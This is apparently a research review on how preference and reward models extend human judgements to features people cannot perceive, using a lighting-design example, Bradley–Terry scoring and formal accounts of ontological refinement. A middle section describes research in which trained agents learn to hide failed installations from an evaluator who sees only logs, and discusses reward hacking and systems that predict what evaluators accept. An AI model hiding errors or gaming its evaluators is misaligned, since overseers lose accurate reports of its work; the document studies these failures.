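# Extending human preferences to stimuli and features humans cannot perceive

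## The question and the ideas it rests on

Engineers train many AI systems on people's choices between options, and the systems then score options that no one has looked at. This works fairly well when the new options differ in ways people can judge, but becomes doubtful when they differ in a property people cannot perceive.

Suppose a system designs lighting for rooms. A *feature* is any measurable property of an option, and the system measures every plan on three: the warmth of the light, the symmetry of the arrangement, and ultraviolet contrast, which is how much the ultraviolet light varies across the room. Human judges walk through pairs of finished rooms and pick the one they prefer. They see the warmth and the symmetry, but ultraviolet contrast is an *unperceived feature*, one that the system represents but the judges can neither sense nor notice.

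Every plan still has some amount of ultraviolet contrast, so the system must either give it weight or ignore it. If the system ignores it, a slightly warmer lamp that throws ultraviolet light into one corner will rank above a cooler lamp that doesn't, and over many plans the search for warmth will determine the ultraviolet pattern. If the system gives it weight, for or against, that weight must come from something other than what the judges saw, and we would want to know its source. The question is what people's preferences imply, if anything, about a feature they cannot perceive, and what a system acting for them should do about it.

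### How a preference model learns from comparisons

A *preference model* is a model trained on human comparisons or ratings that gives any option a score. People who work on language models mostly call it a *reward model*. The training data usually consist of pairs, with a note of which member the judge chose, because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. The predominant way of turning such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring option a to option b depends only on the gap between their scores:

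P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If plan a has a score of 2 and plan b a score of 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73. Judges should therefore pick plan a about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73.

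Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure for language models. Engineers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number, then adjust the model and the layer together so that the texts people chose get higher numbers than the texts they rejected. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If plan a scores 2 and plan b scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the judge picks plan a and 1.31 when the judge picks plan b. Training lowers the average penalty through many small adjustments.

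Engineers choose the model's inputs, and for the lighting system they include all three features. The training labels come from people who saw only two, but nothing in the procedure prevents the model from using the third.

The formula also lets the model predict choices no judge has made. If judges favour a over b at odds of 2.7 to 1, and b over c at the same odds, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that they will favour a over c at about 7.3 to 1, or 88 times in 100. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this rule alone is enough to derive the model. They trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, fonts, animal behaviour and the training of language models.

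A close relative of the model came from the study of perception. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to extend the methods his colleagues used for lifted weights and shades of grey to judgements of excellence, such as which of two handwriting samples is better. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he argued that when someone compares two specimens, some process in that person must differ between them. Because the process fluctuates, the same person may judge the same pair differently on different days, and the scale is derived from the pattern of those fluctuations. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct". If the observer reacts identically to two specimens, the method places them at the same point, however much they differ. Two rooms that differ only in ultraviolet contrast would share a position because the judges can't see the difference, and this would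 not mean that the rooms are equally good.

Pukdee and colleagues worked out what training recovers with unlimited data. If some set of scores fits the judges' choice probabilities exactly, training recovers those probabilities. If none does, for example because judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest on average, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare more often. Both results cover only pairs that occur in the data, so they don't guarantee the probabilities the model gives for kinds of pairs that no judge compared.

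*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy rather than an absolute measure, and that engineers should check its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces. The held-out check is weaker for features people cannot perceive, because it tests the model against more choices by people with the same perceptual limits. A good result shows that the model predicts those choices, but not whether the features the judges missed have any value.

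The formula also assumes that a judge's departures from the underlying scores are random slips, more frequent when the scores are close. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people also depart from what they value in systematic ways, for example when the wording of a choice sways them or when they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Blindness to ultraviolet light looks like an extreme case of systematic error, because averaging repeated judgements will not remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a more fundamental objection, that people construct preferences out of reasons and values rather than having a complete set already formed. If that is right, there may be no existing preference about ultraviolet contrast for a better method to find, only reasons and values from which someone could construct one.

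### From N dimensions to N + 1

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI safety, put the problem in general form in 2015. *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* treats a concept as, among other things, a region in a psychological space whose dimensions are qualities such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch. Suppose someone's concepts have N dimensions, their values refer only to those, and they then acquire one more. Sotala asks what the old values imply in a space of N + 1 dimensions.

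Sotala's illustration uses Flatland, the two-dimensional world of Edwin Abbott's novella. The inhabitants have drawn a rectangle on their plane and declared the inside forbidden. Then they discover height. The rectangle's walls might go up forever or stop at some level, and if they stop, there might be a roof, or travellers might be allowed to enter from above. The inhabitants can't find out by studying the rectangle, because all of these answers agree with it exactly on the original plane. Each answer is an *extension* of the old rule, meaning a scoring of options in the richer world that matches the old scoring wherever the old one applied.

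Landowners faced a very similar problem when aircraft arrived. Until then, a boundary on the ground was enough to settle who could cross a field, but now someone had to decide whether the owner could forbid flights overhead. Courts and legislatures eventually decided that ownership stopped at some height, though nothing in the old deeds would have shown a different decision to be wrong.

New dimensions do not always cause trouble. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and learn to tell them apart at about five. As Sotala notes, hardly any child has values that depend on the difference, so the discovery causes no crisis. The difficulty arises only when a value's old wording covered the new cases by accident.

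The lighting system fits the pattern with N equal to two, but it differs from Flatland in one respect. The Flatlanders' rectangle lay at a single height, zero, whereas the rooms the judges walked through had ultraviolet contrast at whatever levels the lamps happened to produce. The judges' choices are therefore already scattered through the three-dimensional space, and only the description of them is two-dimensional. This makes the evidence richer than Flatland's only if the choices varied with ultraviolet contrast for some reason that concerns its value, which seems unlikely because the judges cannot see it.

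Counting dimensions also simplifies what it would be like to gain one. Some qualities can't occur separately, as nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness. A person who began to see ultraviolet light might well see the colours of things change, and their old judgements of warmth would then shift too. In that case the old space would not simply be a part of the richer one, and we would have to interpret what "agrees with the old scoring" means.

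### How a feature can escape people

Ultraviolet contrast and ultrasound, which starts at about 20,000 vibrations a second, are outside the range of the human judges' senses. An instrument can translate such a feature into something visible or audible, for example by showing ultraviolet as violet on a screen. The judge then reacts to the translation, and a different choice of colours might have produced a different reaction.

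Other features are within the range of the senses but too faint or fine for anyone to notice. A lamp might hang two millimetres off the axis of symmetry, or a wall's texture might have a statistical regularity that shows only over thousands of points. The judges' choices may still contain some information about these features, because Thurstone's model of a fluctuating observer has no sharp threshold below which differences stop affecting choices. A difference that no judge could report might still tip a few choices. If it moved the split from 50–50 to 52–48, the score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula would be 0.08, and it would take about 2,500 comparisons for the shift to reach twice its standard error. An AI system trained on a very large number of comparisons could pick up such an influence even if every judge sincerely denied it. Whether the judges would endorse the influence once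 they learned of it is a separate question.

People can also miss a feature because they lack the concept, even when everything relevant reaches their senses. The child looking at two glasses sees all that an adult sees but does not yet distinguish volume from height. An advanced AI system might sort rooms, molecules or policies by categories that adults lack, much as the child lacks the concept of volume. Teaching might help where sharper eyesight would not, if people can learn the concept. Whether they can learn every useful concept is an open question.

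Some features that people cannot perceive matter through their effects. Their value follows from preferences people already have, together with facts about the world, though finding those facts can take ordinary hard work. Judges comparing two rooms would never detect carbon monoxide, because it has no colour or smell. They lack information about the gas, but they need no new preference to evaluate it. People want to stay alive and the gas kills them, so a system given both facts can mark the room down. The same is true of many effects of ultraviolet light, such as fading curtains, burning skin, and making white shirts glow visibly. A lamp that flickers too fast to notice may give some people headaches.

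The N + 1 question is hardest when it concerns the value a feature might have for how it would look or sound, apart from its effects. Suppose two rooms differ only in their ultraviolet pattern, and this difference never affects anyone's health, furniture or mood. A creature able to see ultraviolet might find one pattern splendid and the other a mess. Someone could reasonably say that the difference doesn't matter if the people who use the room will never see it, or that its importance depends on what they would think of it if they could. Preferences about warmth and symmetry do not obviously favour either answer. A system that treats this kind of value the same way as the harm from carbon monoxide will get one of the two wrong.

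### Experimental aesthetics

Experimental aesthetics is the branch of psychology that uses experiments to study what people like to look at and listen to, and why. It began with the German psychologist Gustav Fechner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* describes his 1876 *Vorschule der Aesthetik* as the most notable starting point of the modern scientific approach to art and beauty. Fechner also worked on measuring sensation, and preference models trace back to him too, because Thurstone presented his law of comparison as already implied in Fechner's law.

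Fechner wanted to build aesthetics "from below", by gathering individual responses and looking for the laws behind them, whereas philosophers had started from general principles. In his best-known experiment, he showed people rectangles of different proportions, and they most often chose the one with sides in the golden ratio, 1 to 1.618. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, Fechner distrusted the result because he worried that people were responding to the rectangle's resemblance to envelopes and books, and later research has not supported a preference for the golden ratio. His worry also applies to the lighting judges. Part of what people like in a visible feature may be what it reminds them of, and a pattern nobody has ever seen has no such associations.

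The better-supported findings are modest. On average, people prefer curves to angles, symmetry to asymmetry, and typical faces to unusual ones, but individual tastes differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the contribution of shared taste at about 50% for the attractiveness of faces and only 10% for liking abstract art. It groups the explanations for individual differences under prior exposure, meaning what each person has already seen and learned. No one has seen ultraviolet patterns, so it is hard to guess whether people who gained the sense would agree at first. That is a reason to be wary of speaking of a single human preference about such patterns.

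In the 1970s Daniel Berlyne proposed that novel and complex things arouse people, and that people like a moderate level of arousal best. If that held generally, one could predict how much people would like a stimulus they had never encountered from its novelty and complexity alone. Tests gave mixed results at best, and researchers have mostly abandoned the theory. No one has found a general law for calculating the appeal of an unfamiliar feature.

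The remaining approach is to present something new and observe the response directly. Experimenters have shown animals and people traits they had never encountered, and have exaggerated familiar stimuli until some drew a stronger response than the natural original (a *supernormal stimulus*). These experiments can show which way a real preference runs outside the range of cases on which it formed. A preference model also goes outside that range when it scores a room unlike any its judges saw. The subjects have to perceive the stimulus, so for ultraviolet contrast the evidence works only by analogy. A strong response is also different from a preference that a person would stand by. A gull chick may peck harder at a painted stick than at its parent's bill, even though the stick is no substitute for the parent.

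## What human judgements can reveal about a feature people do not perceive

Even if judges compared every pair of finished rooms so many times that chance no longer affected their choices, those choices would leave some facts about what they value undetermined. We can work out exactly which facts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) does this for judges who may hold false beliefs about the options. Its model separates what an option is like from what the judge believes it is like, whereas the usual training procedure treats the two as the same.

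### A model of what judges believe

The model starts with a list of features that the judge may care about, which in the lighting example are warmth, symmetry and ultraviolet contrast. A table, Λ, records the true strength of each feature in each option, with a row for each option and a column for each feature. A second table, E, has the same layout and records the strengths the judge believes are there. V is the set of reward vectors the judge might have, where a reward vector gives one weight to each feature. If the engineers know nothing about the judge beforehand, V contains every possible vector.

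If the judge's reward vector is w, an option's true score is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight in w. The engineers need Λw, the list of these scores for all options. The judge's choices depend instead on Ew, the list of scores calculated from the strengths the judge believes the options have. Enough comparisons reveal Ew up to an additive constant, as always with the Bradley–Terry formula. Including a bare room that the judge believes has zero strength on every feature fixes that constant.

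Now suppose that another vector from V, w′, predicts the judge's choices just as well. Then Ew′ = Ew, so the difference d = w′ − w satisfies Ed = 0. In other words, d is a change of weights that alters none of the judge's scores. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the kernel of E, or ker E. If V is closed under adding and scaling, d belongs to V too. The argument also runs backwards: add to w any d that lies in both sets, and the new vector is permitted and fits the choices perfectly. The true scores meanwhile shift by Λd. The *ambiguity*, meaning the set of differences between scorings that fit the same human judgements equally well, is therefore

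Λ(ker E ∩ V)

To find it, take every permitted change of weights that the judge's choices cannot detect, and calculate what each does to the true scores.

The ambiguity vanishes when all of these changes also leave the true scores unchanged, a property that Lang and Forré call completeness. Judges don't have to be right about every option for this to hold. If V is unrestricted, it is enough that each option's true strengths are a weighted combination of the strengths the judge believes the options in the whole set have. Judgements about other rooms can therefore supply the information needed to score a room the judge is badly wrong about, provided the engineers know what the judge believed.

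In their code-review example, a reviewer judges programs by whether they run properly and whether they contain a security vulnerability. One program runs properly but has a vulnerability that the reviewer misses, so its true strengths are (1, 1) and its believed strengths are (1, 0). Suppose the reviewer's weights are 4 for running properly and −10 for a vulnerability. The program scores 4, and it would score 4 whatever the second weight was, so this score does not determine that weight. A second program also runs properly but has an obvious vulnerability, so its believed strengths are (1, 1). The reviewer scores it at −6, and the difference between the two scores gives the missing weight of −10. The system can then score the first program at −6 as well, although the reviewer never found its vulnerability.

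Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the added example. If the engineers already know that the reviewer dislikes two kinds of vulnerability equally, they can restrict V to vectors that give both kinds the same weight. An obvious example of one kind is then enough to determine the weight on the other.

Neither repair carries over easily to ultraviolet contrast. The added program works because the reviewer can see some vulnerabilities, but people walking through a room cannot see the ultraviolet pattern of any lamp, however extreme. The ultraviolet column of E therefore stays at zero, ker E contains every multiple of (0, 0, 1), and the ambiguity includes any multiple of the list of ultraviolet levels. The engineers could hang a sign in each room stating its ultraviolet contrast, which would formally fill the column by giving the judges a belief about the feature. But a judge who reads "ultraviolet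 contrast: 5" knows nothing about how the pattern would look, whereas the code reviewer knows what attackers do with a vulnerability. If pressed, the judges would choose between rooms, and the procedure would turn their choices into a weight. That weight seems more likely to reflect what people associate with the word "ultraviolet" than the appeal of the pattern.

### Two lighting plans

Suppose the true weights are 2 for warmth, 1 for symmetry and an unknown u for ultraviolet contrast. Plan A has strengths (3, 2, 0) and scores 8. Plan B has strengths (2, 2, 5) and scores 6 + 5u, so it is better than plan A if u is above 0.4. The judges notice no ultraviolet contrast in either room, so they act on scores of 8 and 6, and under the Bradley–Terry formula they pick plan A 88% of the time. That figure is the same whatever the value of u, so no number of judgements can show whether u is above or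 below 0.4.

An ordinary preference model will still fit a weight for ultraviolet contrast. If the feature varied independently of warmth and symmetry in the training rooms, the weight will be very close to zero, because that predicts the choices best, and more comparisons will bring it closer. This weight is a good measurement of how much ultraviolet light influences the judges, but it is easy to misread as an estimate of u.

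A different problem arises if ultraviolet contrast equalled warmth in every training room, perhaps because all the lamps came from one manufacturer. Suppose u is 0, so the true weights are (2, 1, 0). The weights (1, 1, 1) then give every training room the same score as the true ones, because moving a point of weight from warmth to ultraviolet contrast changes nothing when the two are equal. The same is true of all weights of the form (2 − k, 1, k). But the scores of plans A and B depend on k, because the two features differ in those plans.

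| Weights for warmth, symmetry, ultraviolet | Plan A (3, 2, 0) | Plan B (2, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 8 | 6 |
| (1.9, 1, 0.1) | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 9 |

Plan B ranks first whenever k exceeds one third. The choices fit every value of k equally well, so the ranking depends on details of the training method. Engineers often penalise the sum of the squared weights to keep the weights small. That sum is 5 for (2, 1, 0) and 3 for (1, 1, 1), the lowest in the family, so the penalty selects (1, 1, 1), which ranks the plans wrongly.

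Better data can fix the second problem. Judges who compare two rooms that differ only in ultraviolet contrast will split 50–50, which forces k to zero. The model then matches the judges on plans A and B, but the engineers get the same result as in the first calculation, a zero that reflects what people can see.

### Features that people half notice

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models choices that depend on a feature people only partly notice. It multiplies the true difference in value between two options, Δ, by an attention factor β. The log-odds of a choice are then η + βΔ, where η represents habits such as favouring the option on the left. When β is 1 and η is 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If β is 0, choices carry no information about Δ, so collecting more of them does not help to estimate it.

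When people notice a feature only partly, then even if η is known, we can estimate only βΔ from the data, which is the true difference multiplied by how strongly people notice it. The gap of 0.08 behind a 52–48 split could come from a difference of 0.08 that people notice fully or a difference of 8 that they notice at a hundredth of full strength. As Xing points out, a comparison may be hard because the options are close or because the difference is hidden, but an ordinary preference model treats the options as close in both cases. Even finding out which option is better takes more comparisons as attention drops. For a one-point difference, Xing's lower bound for getting the direction right with at most a 5% chance of error is 324 comparisons when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01.

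Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example of three items with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Most judges choose the better item in each pair, but they see the difference between the lower two far more clearly than the other differences. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the middle item first, because its lopsided win over the worst item raises its score above the best item's. So for a lighting system, partial sensitivity to a feature isn't necessarily safer than none.

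Xing looked for the effect in 15,001 votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A more than any single set of scores allows. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Pooling votes from many people and questions could also create such circles without any lapse of attention, so the result fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

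A second dataset suggests that response times might help distinguish a small perceived difference from one that people cannot perceive. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was nearer a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times contain information about the size of a difference that the choices lack. This helps only when people perceive the difference, because someone comparing two rooms that differ only in ultraviolet contrast should take as long as they would over a genuine tie.

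### Evaluators who see part of what happened

The options discussed so far stayed fixed while people judged them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system is then trained against the learned scores, and it can then change what evaluators see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only a log of an AI agent's work and forms beliefs about the rest. Training on that evaluator's choices rewards behaviour according to how good the log makes it look.

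They prove that one of two failures must occur whenever this training settles on behaviour that is not truly the best and the truly best behaviour does not look best in the log. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than the best behaviour would because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more. In *overjustification*, the agent makes the evaluator underestimate its work less than the best behaviour would, but doing so makes the real outcome worse.

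In the example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and the agent can suppress the error message. Suppose the evaluator would deduct another 5 points for a hidden failure. If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent stopped there, scoring 1, or hid a failure, scoring −9. An evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% gives this log an expected score of −1, whereas a log that shows the failure gets −4. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent score by 3 points and lowers the real one by 5. The incentive disappears only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, and in Lang and colleagues' simulations the trained behaviour switched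 where the theory predicted.

In the example of overjustification, an agent installs NumPy, a mathematics package for the programming language Python. A successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator thinks silence means success only 10% of the time, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator doesn't want to read. If the evaluator thinks silence means success 90% of the time, the agent learns to skip the installation.

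Lang and colleagues then gave the learning procedure a correct account of what their simulated evaluator believed. This led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average of the rewards for these two outcomes. Reward functions that favour suppression therefore fit the choices as well as the true one does. They prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values.

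Like the judges who cannot detect carbon monoxide, the evaluator in these examples has the relevant values but lacks facts. If a pattern could be valuable only for how it looks, an evaluator who cannot see it would still have no opinion after reading a full account of what happened.

### What optimisation does to a feature left out of the score

Engineers who can't find a weight for ultraviolet contrast might leave it out of the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) calculate what happens when an agent improves the world for a person who cares about several attributes but has put only some of them into the agent's objective. They assume that the person always prefers more of every attribute, that all attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and that each has a lowest possible level.

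If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, or floor. As long as an omitted attribute is above its floor, the agent can raise its score by lowering that attribute and spending the freed resource on one that counts toward the score. The gain might be worth the loss. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility falls below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough and a further condition holds. The condition is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Their main example is a content recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, where the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The ideal is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If only revenue and engagement count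 toward the score and the floors are zero, the recommender ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the others, for a total of about 14.

Ultraviolet contrast may violate these assumptions. If it draws on the same electricity as visible light, the search for warmth will reduce it, as the theorem predicts. But if the warmest lamps happen to give off the most ultraviolet light, the same search will increase it. The theorem also depends on people wanting more of every attribute, and we do not know whether more ultraviolet contrast would be better or worse for them.

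Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, because any gain in the score is then a real gain. They think this would be hard in practice because nobody has a complete list of the omitted attributes. Ultraviolet contrast is easier to hold fixed because the system already measures it. But holding such a feature fixed is only one possible rule for setting u, and the proof gives no reason to think the starting level was a good one.

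Later theoretical results are mostly more discouraging. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives the same distortion for any optimised AI agent whose evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that even measuring every dimension may not help if the weights are wrong. In its example, a kitchen's score rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet the score is highest when the kitchen gives up satisfaction completely.

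Even a small error in a reward can make an agent that maximises it fail. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate step leads an agent to stay there forever instead of reaching the goal. The lighting weights (1.9, 1, 0.1) in the table have a similar problem. They rank plans A and B correctly, but they would favour a version of plan B with an ultraviolet contrast of 20, and a powerful search would find it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that, unless a proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one acting with no information. It also finds that an imperfect proxy can still do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. For the lighting system, that would mean searching only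 among rooms not too different from the ones people judged.

### Using features the judge does not have

The calculation with Λ and E requires engineers to know the judge's list of features and what the judge believed about each option, which nobody knows for a real person. Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement, *belief-model covering*. A model covers the judge's model if, for every reward vector the judge might have, it contains a vector that produces the same judge's scores and the same true scores. The covering model's features can be entirely different from the judge's.

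If the covering model is also complete, engineers can recover the true scores by fitting it to the judge's choices. The covering model contains a counterpart of the judge's real reward vector. Fitting may find a different vector, but that vector will match the counterpart on the judge's scores. Because the model is complete, the two vectors must then match on the true scores too.

A linear translation between ontologies is one way to obtain covering. An *ontology* is the set of features a person or system uses to describe the world. Suppose that each of the judge's features is a fixed weighted sum of the AI system's features, both for how things are and for what the judge believes. If warmth is twice one of the system's features plus half of another, then a weight of 2 on warmth is equivalent to weights of 4 and 1 on those two features. Every reward vector over the judge's features therefore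 has an equivalent over the system's features. The engineers need to know that a translation exists, but not what it is.

Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Its representation of the full situation would provide the true strengths, and a version adapted to mimic the human evaluator would provide the believed ones. This replaces an explicit table of beliefs with two assumptions that may be hard to check. The adapted model must represent what the evaluator believed, and human features must be linear in its representations. Completeness is also required, and a longer list of features makes it harder to meet because there are more weights to determine. In particular, evaluators must at least sometimes believe that any bad feature is present. Ultraviolet contrast fails that test here for the same reason as in the smaller model.

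Another idea is to have the AI system tell the evaluators what they cannot see. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on the system's answers can't guarantee honest ones. During training, a system that reports what it believes and a system that predicts what the evaluator will accept can give identical answers. Their answers differ only on questions the evaluator would get wrong, so even flawless feedback in training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be one that predicts the evaluator. The proof covers training that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour one capable system over another, so it might not apply to methods that inspect a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume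 that people and the AI system share the same variables, so they don't cover systems with concepts that humans lack.

### Assumptions that the proofs cannot test

Lang and Forré's model allows two ways of describing the lighting judges. The first includes ultraviolet contrast in the list of features that their values refer to, with a believed strength of zero everywhere, so its weight can take any value. The second leaves it off the list, on the grounds that nobody values what they have no idea of, so its weight is zero by definition. The judges' choices are identical in both descriptions. The modeller has to choose one before starting the mathematics, and nothing in the proofs determines which. Stuart Armstrong's work on refinement, the step from one model of the world to a richer one, starts from this point. The first description also assumes that a definite u exists, which Zhi-Xuan and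 colleagues' view of preferences puts in doubt.

Most of these results show that bad scorings can fit the evidence, not that training will find them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* states that calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the objectives that training produces. A distribution that favours simple functions seems a natural candidate, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable language can make almost any function likely. In the lighting example, the result depended on k, which came from a routine penalty on large weights. A different network or set of lamps would give a different k, so finding out what real preference models do with an unperceived feature requires training some and measuring it.

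## Formal accounts of carrying a goal into a richer model of the world

Deciding whether ultraviolet contrast should count as something people value requires restating an old goal in new terms. Researchers first studied this problem for artificial agents. An agent may adopt a better model of the world that lacks the terms its goal was stated in. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can't evaluate anything until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

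### Matching the new model to the old one

De Blanc keeps the old scores and builds a map, φ, from the new model's states to the old model's states. The agent gives each new state the score of the corresponding old state. If the correspondence is uncertain, the agent averages the old scores, weighted by probability.

To choose φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of states. For each action, a table gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a further table gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. He also introduces a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the old table and translating the result back. For each action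 x, this means

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new tables. The same should work in the other direction, and the models should agree about sensor readings. A program then searches for the maps with the smallest total error. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for predicting with the wrong probabilities, which becomes infinite if a prediction rules out something that happens.

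In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the new ends to the old ends. Counting from the left, it matches new place 2 to old place 2, new place 4 to old place 3, and the middle place to old places 2 and 3 with a probability of about a half each. Only the right end gets a score of 1, so the agent walks there, as most people would expect.

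The sensor readings count against choosing place 4 as the goal, although it is three steps from the left end, as the old goal was. An agent in place 4 sees neither end, which would be impossible if that place matched the old right end.

Other goals give less obvious results. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 3, the same map would give place 4 a score of 1 and the middle place a score of 0.496. The map is also a compromise, because a step right from the middle always leads to place 4, but the translated prediction gives place 4 only a 36% chance and the right end about 50%.

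De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. The search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve. The formula gives equal weight to errors about movement and errors about sensor readings, and other weights might favour a different map. The map also does not depend on the goal, so it would be the same for an agent that wanted to avoid the right end.

Every new score is an average of old scores, so no ultraviolet pattern could make a room score higher than the best room in the old model or lower than the worst. If ultraviolet light affects nothing that the old model describes, the search would probably match rooms that differ only in ultraviolet contrast to the same old room, and the contrast would not affect their scores. But the method assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, and an ultraviolet camera would be a new sensor. De Blanc lists replaced sensors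 among the open questions.

### Refinements and the cases they leave open

De Blanc looks for a single best translation, whereas Stuart Armstrong asks whether several acceptable ones exist. His *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, E is the set of environments the model covers, and Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others. For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E contains ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q is the ideal gas law.

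A *refinement* of a model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, covers at least the same environments and is at least as good as the old model by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. For example, adding the volume of a mole of the gas's molecules allows Q* to express the van der Waals equation, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure was one environment in the old model, but a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen are separate environments in the new one. A projection, q, maps both back to the old environment by dropping the molecular volume. Some environments in E* may have no old counterpart, so q applies only to part of E*, which Armstrong writes as E*₀.

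An extension of an old reward function R, which Armstrong calls a refactoring, is a reward function R* on the new model that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

For the lighting system, the result depends on which rooms belong to E*₀. If every room does, and q discards each room's ultraviolet contrast, the equation fixes all the scores and gives ultraviolet contrast no weight. But if E*₀ contains only the rooms the judges visited, and these had no ultraviolet contrast, the equation allows ultraviolet contrast any weight. The formalism leaves the choice of E*₀ to the modeller, much as Lang and Forré's model leaves the choice of features.

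### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong's main example, bleggs and rubes, comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bleggs are blue, furry, egg-shaped objects that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow and contain palladium. A person who pays attention only to colour trains an AI system to recognise rubes, so the original reward counts red objects.

The system also detects shape, texture and glow. In training these always match colour, so counting cubes, smooth objects or dark objects gives the same total as counting red ones. Any weighted sum of the four counts also gives this total if the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples gives one point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth, half a point for being dark, and minus one point for being red. The table compares this reward with counting red objects and, once the system learns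 about the metals, with counting objects that contain palladium.

| Object | Count red | Armstrong's mixture | Count palladium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube with fur | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rube coloured blue | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rube containing vanadium | 1 | 1 | 0 |

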